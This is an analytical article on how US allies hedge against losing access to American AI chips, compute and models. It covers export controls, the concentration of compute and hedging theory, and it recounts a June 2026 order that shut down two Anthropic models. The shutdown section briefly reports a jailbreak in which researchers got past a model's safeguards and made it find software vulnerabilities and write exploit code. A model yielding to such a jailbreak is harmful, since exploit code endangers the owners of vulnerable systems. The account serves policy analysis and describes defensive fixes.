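# Hedging between allied states over shared frontier AI and compute

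## What allies share, and who can withdraw it

Hedging between allied states over artificial intelligence (AI) means sharing chips, data centres and models with a friendly government while taking some precautions in case the sharing stops. Governments have reason to consider it because allies share AI on unequal terms. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, so America's allies get theirs mostly from American companies. A supplier state is an ally whose firms and laws control the chips, compute or models that others use. Compute is the processing power, in specialised chips and data centres, needed to build and run a model. A dependent ally relies on a supplier state for some layer of AI. The same country can be both. The Netherlands, for example, buys American AI services, but a Dutch company makes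 machines that factories need to produce the best American-designed chips.

States have long worried about depending on allies, and much of the present vocabulary for that worry comes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder's 1984 article *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*. Abandonment is the fear that a partner will leave the alliance or fail to help when it matters. Charles de Gaulle voiced it in 1961, when he asked John F. Kennedy whether the United States would really give up New York to save Paris. Entrapment is the fear that a partner will drag its ally into a conflict the ally does not want. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington in December 1950 because he worried that American escalation in Korea would pull Britain into a war with China. Snyder argued that reducing one fear tends to increase the other. Closer ties make a state harder for its protector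 to abandon but easier to drag into a conflict, and looser ties have the opposite effect.

A dependent ally may lose an AI model that its cyber defenders rely on, or it may keep the model on condition that it follows the supplier's policy on other issues. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, name limits on technology cooperation with China among the conditions a supplier could attach to continued access.

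### Training, inference and export controls

A developer trains a model once and then runs it many times. In training, chips process a huge body of data and adjust billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone who holds the finished weights and has enough compute can run the model to get answers or actions, which is called inference.

Training and inference make different demands on a country. Training clusters can draw hundreds of megawatts and cause rapid swings in power, according to *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026), while inference runs continuously and its total demand for energy, water and network capacity builds up over time. Many countries can manage some inference but no serious training. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a census of public cloud computing that divides countries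 into three groups: a "Compute North" with enough capacity to develop AI, a "Compute South" that can mainly deploy it, and a "Compute Desert" with no meaningful capacity.

Developers also differ in whether they publish a model's weights. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on computers it owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet.

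An export control is a rule that requires a supplier to get a government licence before providing a technology to foreigners. The government can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. American controls cover shipments out of the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. They can also cover goods made abroad with American technology, so Washington can regulate a chip that never enters the United States.

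Woodward and Rogoyski trace how these controls came to AI in stages. In October 2022 the United States tightened its restrictions on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations, and it sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies received preferential access, while most other countries, including some allies, faced caps on the computing power they could import. The Trump administration rescinded that framework in May 2025, before its main requirements took effect, but the underlying legal authority stayed in place. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used that authority against a running service, and its order led the American developer Anthropic to shut down its two most advanced models worldwide. Until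 then, a foreigner's remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export.

Export-control rules are still changing. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 4 December 2026) discusses a new interim rule from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and further legislation on the way. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published two days earlier, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds described a choice between a transactional approach to China and robust enforcement of the controls on chips and compute. They thought a middle path was more likely than either.

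### How concentrated the supply is

A common estimate is that the United States and China hold about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier AI. The figure appears in the Sovereign AI Index, a database of government-backed AI projects kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the index's main page, rests the number on data from the research organisation Epoch AI. As of May 2025, Epoch AI put about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI work.)

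The evidence behind that round number is limited. The dataset covered an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's cluster performance. Epoch AI believed the distribution to be broadly representative, but has since retired the dataset. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

Epoch's newer estimate, based on customs records, is lower. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives the United States 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18 per cent for the rest of the world, nearly twice the share that the older figure implied. The correction changes little for a dependent ally, because the American share is close to three-quarters in both estimates and is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, gives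 the United States 78 per cent of the compute added in the first half of 2026.

These figures describe where chips are located. The gap between the two leaders is even wider in ownership. By Epoch AI's count, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share owned by Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and any compute they rent abroad. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, rent almost all of their compute.

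A government that wants to stop supply acts mostly through companies, whose share of AI compute rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the supply chain into 137 elements. They find that companies headquartered in Switzerland are present in nine elements, while Swiss territory hosts one. Vietnamese companies are present in one, while Vietnamese territory hosts four. Liu and Turobov point out that neither kind of presence establishes government control by itself.

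Models are the most concentrated of all. According to CNAS, American and Chinese companies developed virtually all the top-ranked ones. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train general-purpose models. However, in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) judged that neither had reached the frontier as of 30 July 2026. They set the frontier at 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training compute, following a Californian law.

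### From the chip factory to the running model

The supply chain starts with the machines that make chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese and American firms supply much of the other equipment. The Dutch, Japanese and American governments can refuse licences for new machines or for servicing. A refusal takes effect slowly because a factory keeps the machines it has. The factory first loses access to the next generation of machines, then to spare parts and the makers' engineers. Most dependent allies have no advanced chip factory, so they would notice only later, when chips ran short. The United States also depends on some allies for this equipment, which gives those allies leverage over it.

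According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia's designs account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, Google and Amazon supply much of the remainder, and TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost every leading AI chip. Washington can stop deliveries by refusing an export licence, and a disruption in Taiwan could stop them without anyone deciding to. A US order ends new shipments as soon as it takes effect, but chips already installed keep working.

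Allies that are cut off from buying more compute quickly lose their share of the world total. Emberson calculated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Suppose an ally owned 1 per cent of the world's AI compute when it was cut off. At that rate, it would own about 0.3 per cent a year later and less than 0.1 per cent after two years. It could still do everything it did before, but it would fall behind on work that depends on keeping pace, most clearly training frontier models.

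Epoch AI defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that run hardware specialised for AI and share a hardware owner or operator. Who operates it matters more here than where it is. If a national agency owns the chips and runs the building, a foreign order stops only new equipment and support. If an American cloud company runs it, the company can lock customers out remotely on the day it receives the order, wherever the building stands. Chatham House, the London policy institute, describes most countries' cloud computing as almost entirely dependent on American providers, which exposes them to this kind of lockout.

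Building at home reduces that exposure but does not end it. More than three-fifths of the projects in the CNAS index disclose a foreign partner, four-fifths of those involve an American company, and Nvidia alone supplies GPUs for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS judges that a national data centre built to escape American clouds only moves the dependence to another layer of American technology. Replacing lost capacity is also slow and expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would cost three to five billion dollars and need 130 to 180 megawatts of grid supply, and the power and cooling equipment takes years to arrive.

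Unlike everything earlier in the chain, model weights are a file, and no government, whether in Beijing or Washington, can recall a copy that has been downloaded. The developer or its government can still withhold the next version. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on ordinary disks. Holding them in working memory would take at least twenty Nvidia H200 chips, with about 140 gigabytes each, so the usefulness of a downloaded copy depends on the hardware available to run it. Closed weights normally stay under the developer's control. If a developer does place a copy on machines that an ally runs, an order could immediately make using it unlawful, but the file would still work, and the ally would have to choose between obeying the order and continuing to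 use the model.

Most users have neither the weights nor the chips. They reach a closed model through a website or a programming interface, which lets their own software send requests to the model. The developer can end the service for one customer, one country or everyone, and its government can order it to. The effect is immediate, as it was in June 2026. Restoring the service is technically just as quick, and a supplier can restore it for some allies before others.

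The table sets the layers side by side for a dependent ally whose supplier state orders a stop.

| Layer | Who can stop it | How fast a stop takes effect | How reversible it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | Dutch, Japanese and American governments | Months to years; existing machines keep running | Sales can resume, but a factory does not recover the lost time |
| Chips | The United States; Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of them | At once for new deliveries; installed chips keep working | Deliveries can resume, after the ally has lost ground |
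| Data centres under foreign operators | The operator and its home government | At once, by remote lockout | Quick if the operator reopens access; years if the ally must build its own |
| Data centres under national operators | Foreign governments can stop only new equipment and support | Gradual | Supply can resume while the centre keeps running |
| Open weights | Nobody, for copies already downloaded; the developer or its government, for new versions | No effect on existing copies | Nothing to reverse for existing copies; new releases can resume |
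| Closed model over the internet | The developer and its home government | At once | Quick, if the supplier agrees, and possibly for some allies only |

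## What hedging means, and how it works inside an alliance

The word "hedging" came to politics from finance. A farmer who agrees at planting time on a price for part of the harvest gives up some profit if prices rise but loses less if they fall.

*Choosing not to choose* (Figiaconi, 2025) recounts how international relations scholars borrowed the term "hedging" around the turn of the century to describe how Southeast Asian governments were handling the rise of China. The discipline's two standard categories, balancing and bandwagoning, did not fit. A state balances when it joins others against the power that threatens it most, or builds up its own forces against that power. It bandwagons when it joins the threatening power, for safety or for a share of the spoils. Most Southeast Asian states did neither, and instead cultivated ties with both China and the United States while avoiding a choice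 between them.

Scholars still disagree about what counts as hedging. A government that stores AI model weights or trains its own model may or may not be hedging, depending on the definition.

### What the definitions count and exclude

*Light or Heavy Hedging*, by the political scientist Cheng-Chwee Kuik with Gilbert Rozman, describes hedging as insurance for a state that faces high stakes and high uncertainty. A state is hedging only if it does three things at once: it refuses to take sides between competing powers, pursues opposite measures that offset one another, and uses those measures to protect its gains and build a fallback position.

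Some of the offsetting measures bring benefits while relations with a big power are good. The hedger trades with the power, draws it into shared institutions and supports it on selected issues. Other measures limit the damage if relations sour. The hedger builds trade links elsewhere, uses diplomacy to stop any one power from dominating, and forms defence partnerships without naming an enemy. A "heavy" hedger does more to protect itself than a "light" one. During Barack Obama's "rebalance" to Asia, Kuik classed Malaysia as a light hedger despite its territorial dispute with China, and Singapore as a heavier one.

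Kuik still uses the three attributes but now calls them active neutrality, inclusive diversification and adaptive offsets, according to a notice for a lecture he gave in August (Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, *CAG Book Talk*, 2026). *Theorizing Hedging* (Kuik 2026) argues that international conditions largely explain whether a state hedges, while domestic politics explains what form the hedge takes.

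Darren Lim and Zack Cooper (2015) argue in *Reassessing hedging* that scholars use the word too freely, and that an act should not count as hedging if it does no harm to a state's security relationships. They redefine hedging as signalling that leaves the great powers unsure how far a smaller state shares their security interests. A trade mission to Beijing would rarely qualify, because Washington learns nothing from it about what the state would do in a war. Refusing to let American forces use a port might qualify. Far fewer acts count as hedging under this definition, as Lim and Cooper intended.

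Kei Koga's "conventional hedging" combines the two older categories, military balancing and economic bandwagoning, so a state can arm itself against a power while profiting from that power's markets. In *Hedging for Balancing* (2024), Koga finds that Japan balances against China through its American alliance, and that the relative decline of American influence has also pushed it into a related strategy he calls security hedging. An ally can therefore hedge under Koga's definition but not under Kuik's, which requires neutrality.

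Jürgen Haacke and John Ciorciari object to mixed definitions of this kind. If hedging can include balancing, then a state that openly resists a foreign power by military means is also "hedging" whenever it trades with that power, and almost every state qualifies. In *Hedging as Risk Management* (2022), they separate the two by the kind of danger a state faces. A state balances against a threat, which comes from a country that appears to have both the intent and the capability to do harm now. It hedges to manage a risk, which is harm that may never come, and weighs that risk by its likelihood and probable impact. An alliance can itself create such risks, including dependency, domination, and the abandonment and entrapment that Snyder described. Haacke and Ciorciari leave out the pursuit of profit, which Kuik counts as half of the strategy.

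Non-alignment resembles hedging because a non-aligned state also declines to take sides. Kuik distinguishes the two by noting that a non-aligned state, unlike a hedging one, need not pursue measures that counteract one another. Figiaconi instead classifies hedging as a form of neutrality, which would exclude treaty allies from the definition.

Ordinary diversification is harder to distinguish from hedging because the purchases can be identical. A health ministry may rent computing from two cloud companies to get a better price or survive a technical failure. Another ministry may sign the same two contracts because it fears that a foreign government will order one of the companies to stop service. Haacke and Ciorciari confine hedging to risks that come from states, so only the second ministry is hedging. A practical test is whether the government would still pay for the second supplier if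 it fully trusted the first supplier's home government. If so, the spending is ordinary diversification.

The test depends on motives, and governments do not always have a single motive. Haacke and Ciorciari cite work by John Hemmings on American, Japanese and Australian responses to China, which suggests that apparent hedging may simply result from ministries pursuing different aims. This could easily happen in AI policy, where a defence ministry may commit to an American cloud while an industry ministry funds a domestic competitor, without anyone having decided to insure against the United States.

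### Whether a treaty ally can hedge

A mutual defence treaty commits a state in advance to one side in certain wars. By Kuik's definition, such a state has already chosen, so storing model weights or spare chips cannot make it a hedger. Lim and Cooper reach nearly the same conclusion, arguing that existing treaties with the United States reinforce balancing. In her Asan Forum essay *Southeast Asian Strategies toward the Great Powers*, Evelyn Goh writes that treaty allies "cannot really be said to be hedging" when the term means ambiguity between two great powers. She therefore grouped Thailand and the Philippines as American allies, apart from hedgers such as Malaysia and Indonesia.

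Kuik has been less strict when describing what governments do. *Hedging via Institutions* (Kuik 2022) included close American allies among the governments that were spreading their risks and cultivating fallback positions, before there was an agreed name for this behaviour.

*Indo-Pacific Allies Are Hedging, Not Balancing*, a 2026 policy analysis from the University of Maryland, proposes the term "allied hedging" and distinguishes it from traditional hedging by what the state is unsure about. A traditional hedger is unsure what the great powers intend and avoids depending on any of them. An allied hedger is fairly sure that China threatens it but unsure that the United States will help. If it trusted the United States, it would simply join it in balancing against China. Instead, it strengthens the alliance while insuring against its failure. It finds other security partners, builds up its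 own capabilities, turns down some American requests and occasionally makes tactical approaches to Beijing.

In Snyder's terms, the extra partners and capabilities insure against abandonment, while the refusals mostly protect against entrapment. The Maryland analysis places allied hedging on a continuum between balancing and traditional hedging, with its cases at different points.

Japan is close to the balancing end. It has deepened its defence ties with Australia, the Philippines and South Korea, and it loosened its limits on arms exports enough to sell Australia naval vessels worth more than $6.5 billion. It has also become skilled at refusing politely. In March 2026 Donald Trump asked the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, for military help in reopening the Strait of Hormuz during the American war with Iran. She appeared to agree and joined a carefully worded allied statement, but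 avoided a firm commitment. Japan also promised to finance $550 billion of investment in the United States by 2029 in return for lower tariffs, then steered the money towards energy and critical minerals it needs for its own economic security.

Australia is spending $425 billion over ten years to modernise its forces, and says one aim is greater self-reliance. It has signed mutual defence treaties with Fiji and Papua New Guinea, and still gives American submarines access to a base in Western Australia. During the Iran war it sent forces to the Persian Gulf to help with missile defence, but presented the deployment as a response to a request from the United Arab Emirates. This let the government avoid both refusing Washington and joining an unpopular American-led war.

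The Philippines is the most exposed of these allies. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. has expanded exercises with American forces and continued to develop the sites they can use. In August 2026 he also publicly assured Beijing that the United States would not be allowed to launch strikes from Philippine soil, and his government has signalled that it is open to exploring for offshore oil and gas with China. A University of Maryland analysis describes these as tactical moves to manage risk, unlike the turn towards China under his predecessor, Rodrigo Duterte. South Korea also belongs to the group, although its slower and more public resistance to American demands brought retaliation in 2026.

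Thailand is also an American ally, but it behaves like a traditional hedger. Over two decades it has come to see China as less of a threat, so the alliance and any doubts about Washington matter less to it. Thailand and Japan both have alliances with the United States and face the same unpredictable president, yet only Japan combines doubt about its patron with a strong fear of China. A treaty alone therefore does not determine how an ally behaves. The Philippines under Duterte is another example, since its policy swung towards Beijing and back while the treaty stayed in place.

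Much of the evidence also fits other explanations. Washington has asked its allies to spend more on defence, so a larger Australian military could be insurance against the United States, compliance with its request, or both. The refusals over Iran are better evidence that allies are keeping some distance, but reluctance to fight in a particular war is weak evidence of whether Japan expects American help in its own defence.

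The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order* (2026) draws on many of the same facts but describes Australia, Japan, Poland and Britain as "stewarding", meaning that they tighten their alignment with Washington and build ties with one another to preserve the existing order. On this reading they are not hedging, because they seek neither ambiguity nor distance from the United States. Japan, Britain and Italy, for instance, have stressed from the start that their planned fighter aircraft will work with American forces. The disagreement is partly about words. A fighter that operates smoothly beside American aircraft, and that its makers can build without an American prime contractor, supports the alliance while it lasts and is worth even more if it ends. Stewarding and allied hedging also differ in motive, but the aircraft project is consistent with either one.

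### Doubt about Washington or dependence on Beijing

A competing view traces the allies' behaviour to their trade with China. They rely on the United States for security and on China for much of their income, so they avoid offending either. A University of Maryland analysis acknowledges that this dependence limits how far allies can push back against Beijing, but rejects it as the main cause. It argues that by 2026 Chinese pressure had removed most of the allies' uncertainty about China, and that they were reducing their dependence on Chinese supply chains. Japan, Australia, South Korea and the Philippines all joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to reduce that dependence.

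The best support for the economic view comes from the American political scientist Victor Cha. According to the East-West Center, Cha found only three instances of hedging among the cases he studied. Some allies had "quietly but persistently" moved away from the United States and towards China, mainly from fear of Chinese economic retaliation. But Cha added that they gave way to this pressure because they lacked confidence in the United States, so his finding supports both explanations.

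Trade alone predicts the allies' behaviour poorly. In the chapter on Australia that Kuik and Rozman introduce, Malcolm Cook found that the country's trade dependence on China was very high and growing, yet it remained committed to American leadership. The timing also supports doubt about the patron as an explanation, though less neatly than the Maryland account implies. That account describes the allies as moving towards balancing in Trump's first term and dates the shift to his second. But *From attractiveness to hard hedging* (2023) found that some allies distanced themselves from Washington under Obama and in Trump's first term, and it too attributed this to weak American security assurance.

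It is less clear how far the shift will go. In *My Latest for Foreign Affairs*, Kelly (2025) expected allies to stay close to Trump in the short term and drift away noticeably over perhaps ten years. The insurance that the Maryland account describes in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, because a government can start preparing for a weaker alliance long before it loosens its ties.

The two explanations predict different behaviour on AI. An ally that doubts Washington would pay for AI resources it can use without American permission, such as its own data centres or models from other allies. An ally that fears Chinese retaliation would be slow to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, whatever it thinks of American reliability. A government could do both, so a supplier state that assumes every reluctant ally is hedging against it will sometimes misread what the ally fears.

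### Four AI policies put to the test

A dependent ally might download the best open-weight models and keep them on government machines in case American services stop. Having this fallback does not make the ally neutral between the United States and China, so Kuik's definition excludes it. Lim and Cooper also exclude it, because storing the models costs little and does not indicate where the ally would stand in a war. Haacke and Ciorciari would include it if the government is guarding against a foreign state's decision. It also counts as allied hedging if the ally is doing it because it doubts its patron. The case is harder if the ally starts running Chinese models in its defence ministry, because Washington might then question how far the two still share security interests.

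Training a national model on imported chips is expensive, but expense alone does not make a policy a hedge. The project gives the ally its own weights, which protects it if an American developer withdraws a closed model. It does not protect the ally against a halt in chip exports. It may even make a halt more damaging, because the next training run will need new hardware and the ally will have built an industry that depends on it. A government should therefore be able to name the specific loss that a project covers, and "dependence on the United States" is too broad.

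An ally might join a supply pact while funding a rival to it. For example, it might take part in Pax Silica and also help pay for a middle-power group that develops chips and models outside American control. This is the clearest allied hedge of the four, because the ally gains from the pact if it holds and from the rival if the pact fails. Under Lim and Cooper's definition, it matters a great deal who runs the rival. Funding a Japanese or European project would leave the ally's position on China clear, while funding one with Chinese backing would make it ambiguous.

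Taking American chips while keeping Chinese ties is closest to Kuik's idea of hedging. *The Hedgers* (2026) counts the UAE and Saudi Arabia among eight states that navigate between the great powers, and neither has a mutual defence treaty with Washington to reconcile with that position. For them, Chinese telecoms networks or research links can offset reliance on American chips. Haacke and Ciorciari would ask whether the state keeps those links for protection or for profit.

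South Korea is an example of why the type of hedging needs to be specified. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) groups South Korea with Singapore and India as a "technological swing state", one that delays commitments to keep access to several AI ecosystems. Tran attributes the delay to uncertainty over which technologies and rules will prevail, since an early choice could lock a country into the losing side. This is hedging between technological ecosystems, which can coexist with a firm military alliance and need not imply any doubt about American protection.

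The table applies each definition to the four policies.

| Policy | Kuik | Lim and Cooper | Koga | Haacke and Ciorciari | Allied hedging (University of Maryland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storing open weights | No; a fallback without neutrality | No; almost no cost to security ties | Not by itself | Yes, if it guards against another state's decision | Yes, if the ally doubts its patron |
| Training a national model on imported chips | No, for a treaty ally | No; expensive, but not ambiguous | Not by itself | Yes, against loss of a model; no, against loss of chips | Yes, with the same limit |
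| Joining a supply pact while funding a rival | No, for a treaty ally | Only if the rival makes its alignment unclear | Yes, as security hedging | Yes, if the rival is there as protection | Yes |
| Taking American chips while keeping Chinese ties | Yes, for a state that avoids taking sides | Yes, if the ties affect security | Yes, if the state also balances militarily against China | Yes, if the ties reduce risk; no, if they only bring profit | Only as a tactical step by an ally; otherwise traditional hedging |

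The Maryland definition is the most useful for a dependent ally, because it covers the danger of losing American supply and does not require neutrality towards China. It needs to be combined with the stricter risk-based definition. Otherwise every national AI programme could count as a hedge, including those that a government would have funded anyway for jobs or prestige.

### When hedging fails

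Hedging can end badly. Alexander Korolev's *When Hedging Fails*, a short book published by Cambridge University Press in December 2025, compares five states that tried to hedge between great powers. Korolev counts hedging as a success if the state keeps both its territory and its capacity to act independently, and as a failure if it loses either, for example by becoming more dependent on a protector.

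By that measure, Georgia under Mikheil Saakashvili and Ukraine under Viktor Yanukovych failed, while Malaysia and Vietnam succeeded. The Philippines succeeded only partly, because it gave up some autonomy for security.

Korolev explains the difference by three conditions. The most important is structural uncertainty, meaning how unclear the great powers' relative strength is and how openly they work against each other in the region. In his model, this uncertainty makes hedging possible for a small state. While the great powers are still working out their relative positions, the small state can deal with both and recover from mistakes. Once they are plainly competing, each presses its neighbours to choose a side. One sign of this is that a great power signs defence agreements or deploys troops near its rival's borders.

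As the pressure rises, a hedger needs a protective option, such as a credible security commitment from outside, and leaders who judge the situation soberly, a quality Korolev calls geopolitical prudence. Georgia's leaders lacked it in 2008. Russia had spent years modernising its forces and was far stronger than Georgia, but they believed that its military was still backward and that Russia would not dare to invade.

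As Korolev acknowledges, five cases can make his theory plausible but can't confirm it. He chose them partly for their outcomes, so they can't be used to estimate how often hedging fails. All five states were caught between rivals, and none was insuring itself against a friendly supplier of technology. If an American company closes an ally's account, the ally loses no territory but can lose autonomy, and Korolev's conditions help explain how.

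If competition between the United States and China intensifies, Washington has more reason to demand that buyers of American chips give up Chinese equipment, and a state that depends on both countries finds it harder to refuse. An ally threatened by China also needs American protection more, so a quarrel with Washington over AI becomes more dangerous just when the ally's doubts about supply may be growing.

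To protect itself against losing access to its supplier's AI, an ally needs a fallback that already works. If it announces a national model before it has the compute to run one, it may annoy its supplier and still have nothing to use after a cutoff. Replacement data centres take so long to build that a government cannot wait for clear evidence that its supplier has turned hostile. It also needs to estimate honestly what its fallback can do. A government that assumes its stored model matches the latest American one may refuse a demand from its supplier without being able to cope with the consequences.

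A hedge can also fail because the patron notices it. Kuik calls hedging a policy without pronouncement, since a state that announces it invites the suspicion it hoped to avoid. Governments struggle to hedge quietly in AI because parliaments vote on the budgets and ministers want publicity for new data centres. They can, however, describe the spending as industrial policy or as a contribution to allied strength, which is often partly true. Japan handled the Hormuz request in a similar way, with Takaichi giving Washington the impression that she agreed while keeping her commitments small.

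The more an ally tries to gain from hedging, the harder the hedge is to conceal. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How Smaller States Survive a World on Fire* warns that states which hedge to extract gains from great-power competition often raise the stakes and become more vulnerable. An ally that stores an open model as a reserve gives its supplier little to object to. If the ally instead bargains, by threatening to buy Chinese chips unless American ones become cheaper, the supplier may withdraw the access the ally wanted to protect.

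## Loss of access, coercion and unreliability

An ally can lose access to its supplier's AI even if it hasn't been negotiating over anything or offended anyone. Before it hedges, its government has to work out what kind of loss it fears.

One danger is coercion. The supplier could cut off a service, or threaten to, in order to make the ally change its conduct, for instance by dropping a tax on American technology companies. Another is unreliability. The supplier could stop the service for everyone, including the ally, because of a security scare or a political quarrel at home.

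Supply can also continue on worse terms. The supplier might make access conditional on how the ally handles Chinese equipment, or keep selling an older model while reserving the newest one for its own agencies and companies. It might also give the ally full access but monitor how it uses the model. When cyber defenders ask a model to check their code, anyone who can read the logs can learn where their systems are weak.

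### Weaponised interdependence

Global networks tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can use it against everyone who depends on the network. In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this weaponised interdependence. To use this power, a state with a hub on its territory also needs laws and agencies that can give orders to the companies running the hub.

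Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory's two mechanisms to AI. The chokepoint effect is the power to cut others off from the network, and the panopticon effect is the power to monitor what passes through it. Governments have used SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks arrange international payments, in both ways. After September 2001 the US Treasury used its records to trace terrorist money, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European and American pressure.

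A ministry can switch to another frontier model whether or not anybody else does, provided the other model is good enough. A bank can't leave SWIFT as easily, because it needs the network that other banks use, and a better-designed rival with no members is worthless. The strength of the AI chokepoint therefore depends on how much better the best model is than the best one the ally could use instead. Woodward and Rogoyski expect coercion to drive customers towards alternatives, and to do so faster if it is repeated.

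### The June 2026 shutdown

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked requests likely to help a hacker. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity, through its Project Glasswing programme.

At 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. The company could not give any foreign national access to either model without a licence, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it did, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. The order applied worldwide and covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The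 company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, a law firm's commentary.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Even parts of the National Security Agency, America's signals intelligence service, lost access to Mythos (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*).

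The US government and Anthropic disagree about whether the danger from Anthropic's model Fable justified export controls. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way of prompting Fable that got past its safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's version, as told by the former White House AI adviser David Sacks. In this account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls as a last resort when it refused.

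Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the order a misunderstanding. Its later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including much weaker ones and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

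Other explanations circulated. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) described American concern that Mythos had gone to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications provider. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* cautions that only one source supports a related claim that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Because the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, some observers suspected that the government was singling the company out.

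Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic supply Mythos to organisations on an approved list, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor counted more than 100 institutions on the list and described them as American. Fable remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to adjust the licence requirements, and to change the list "at any time".

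A third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models. Fable returned worldwide the next day, nearly three weeks after it went offline. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It had also promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to Frenkel and Swanson, Commerce kept the right to reconsider if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed.

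### From exporting goods to using a service

American export rules cover physical goods such as chips, but also "technology", meaning the information needed to develop or use a controlled item. Technology can be exported without crossing a border. Giving controlled technology to a foreign engineer in California counts as an export to that engineer's home country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

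Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the June order might have controlled. The model's weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself, but customers never receive them, so controlling them would affect only some of Anthropic's foreign staff. The model's answers might also qualify, since instructions for a cyberattack could count as controlled technology. The broadest target is any use of the running model. Anthropic read the order this way, as did the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

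Controlling the use of Fable is hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's earlier practice. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In 2016 the department also said that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as releasing it. Someone who sends Fable a prompt receives an answer but does not see the weights or source code.

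The government could reply that access leaks the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can, with much work, reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover that version. The letter also fit poorly with the rule it cited, which was about military intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, while the letter applied to the citizens of every allied state.

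The Anthropic directive was an "is informed" letter, which Commerce uses to notify a company privately that it now needs a licence, with immediate effect. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned particular customers, whereas this one covered every foreigner.

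In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use of controlled American technology from abroad. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. A company challenged the June order in court on 23 June, and the Commerce Department withdrew the controls a week later.

### What allies have been able to use since July

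Fable went back on general sale in the United States and abroad on 1 July. But the end of the legal controls did not by itself restore Mythos to America's allies. At that point, Anthropic had restored it only to the American organisations approved in June, and was still coordinating with the government about other partners at home and abroad.

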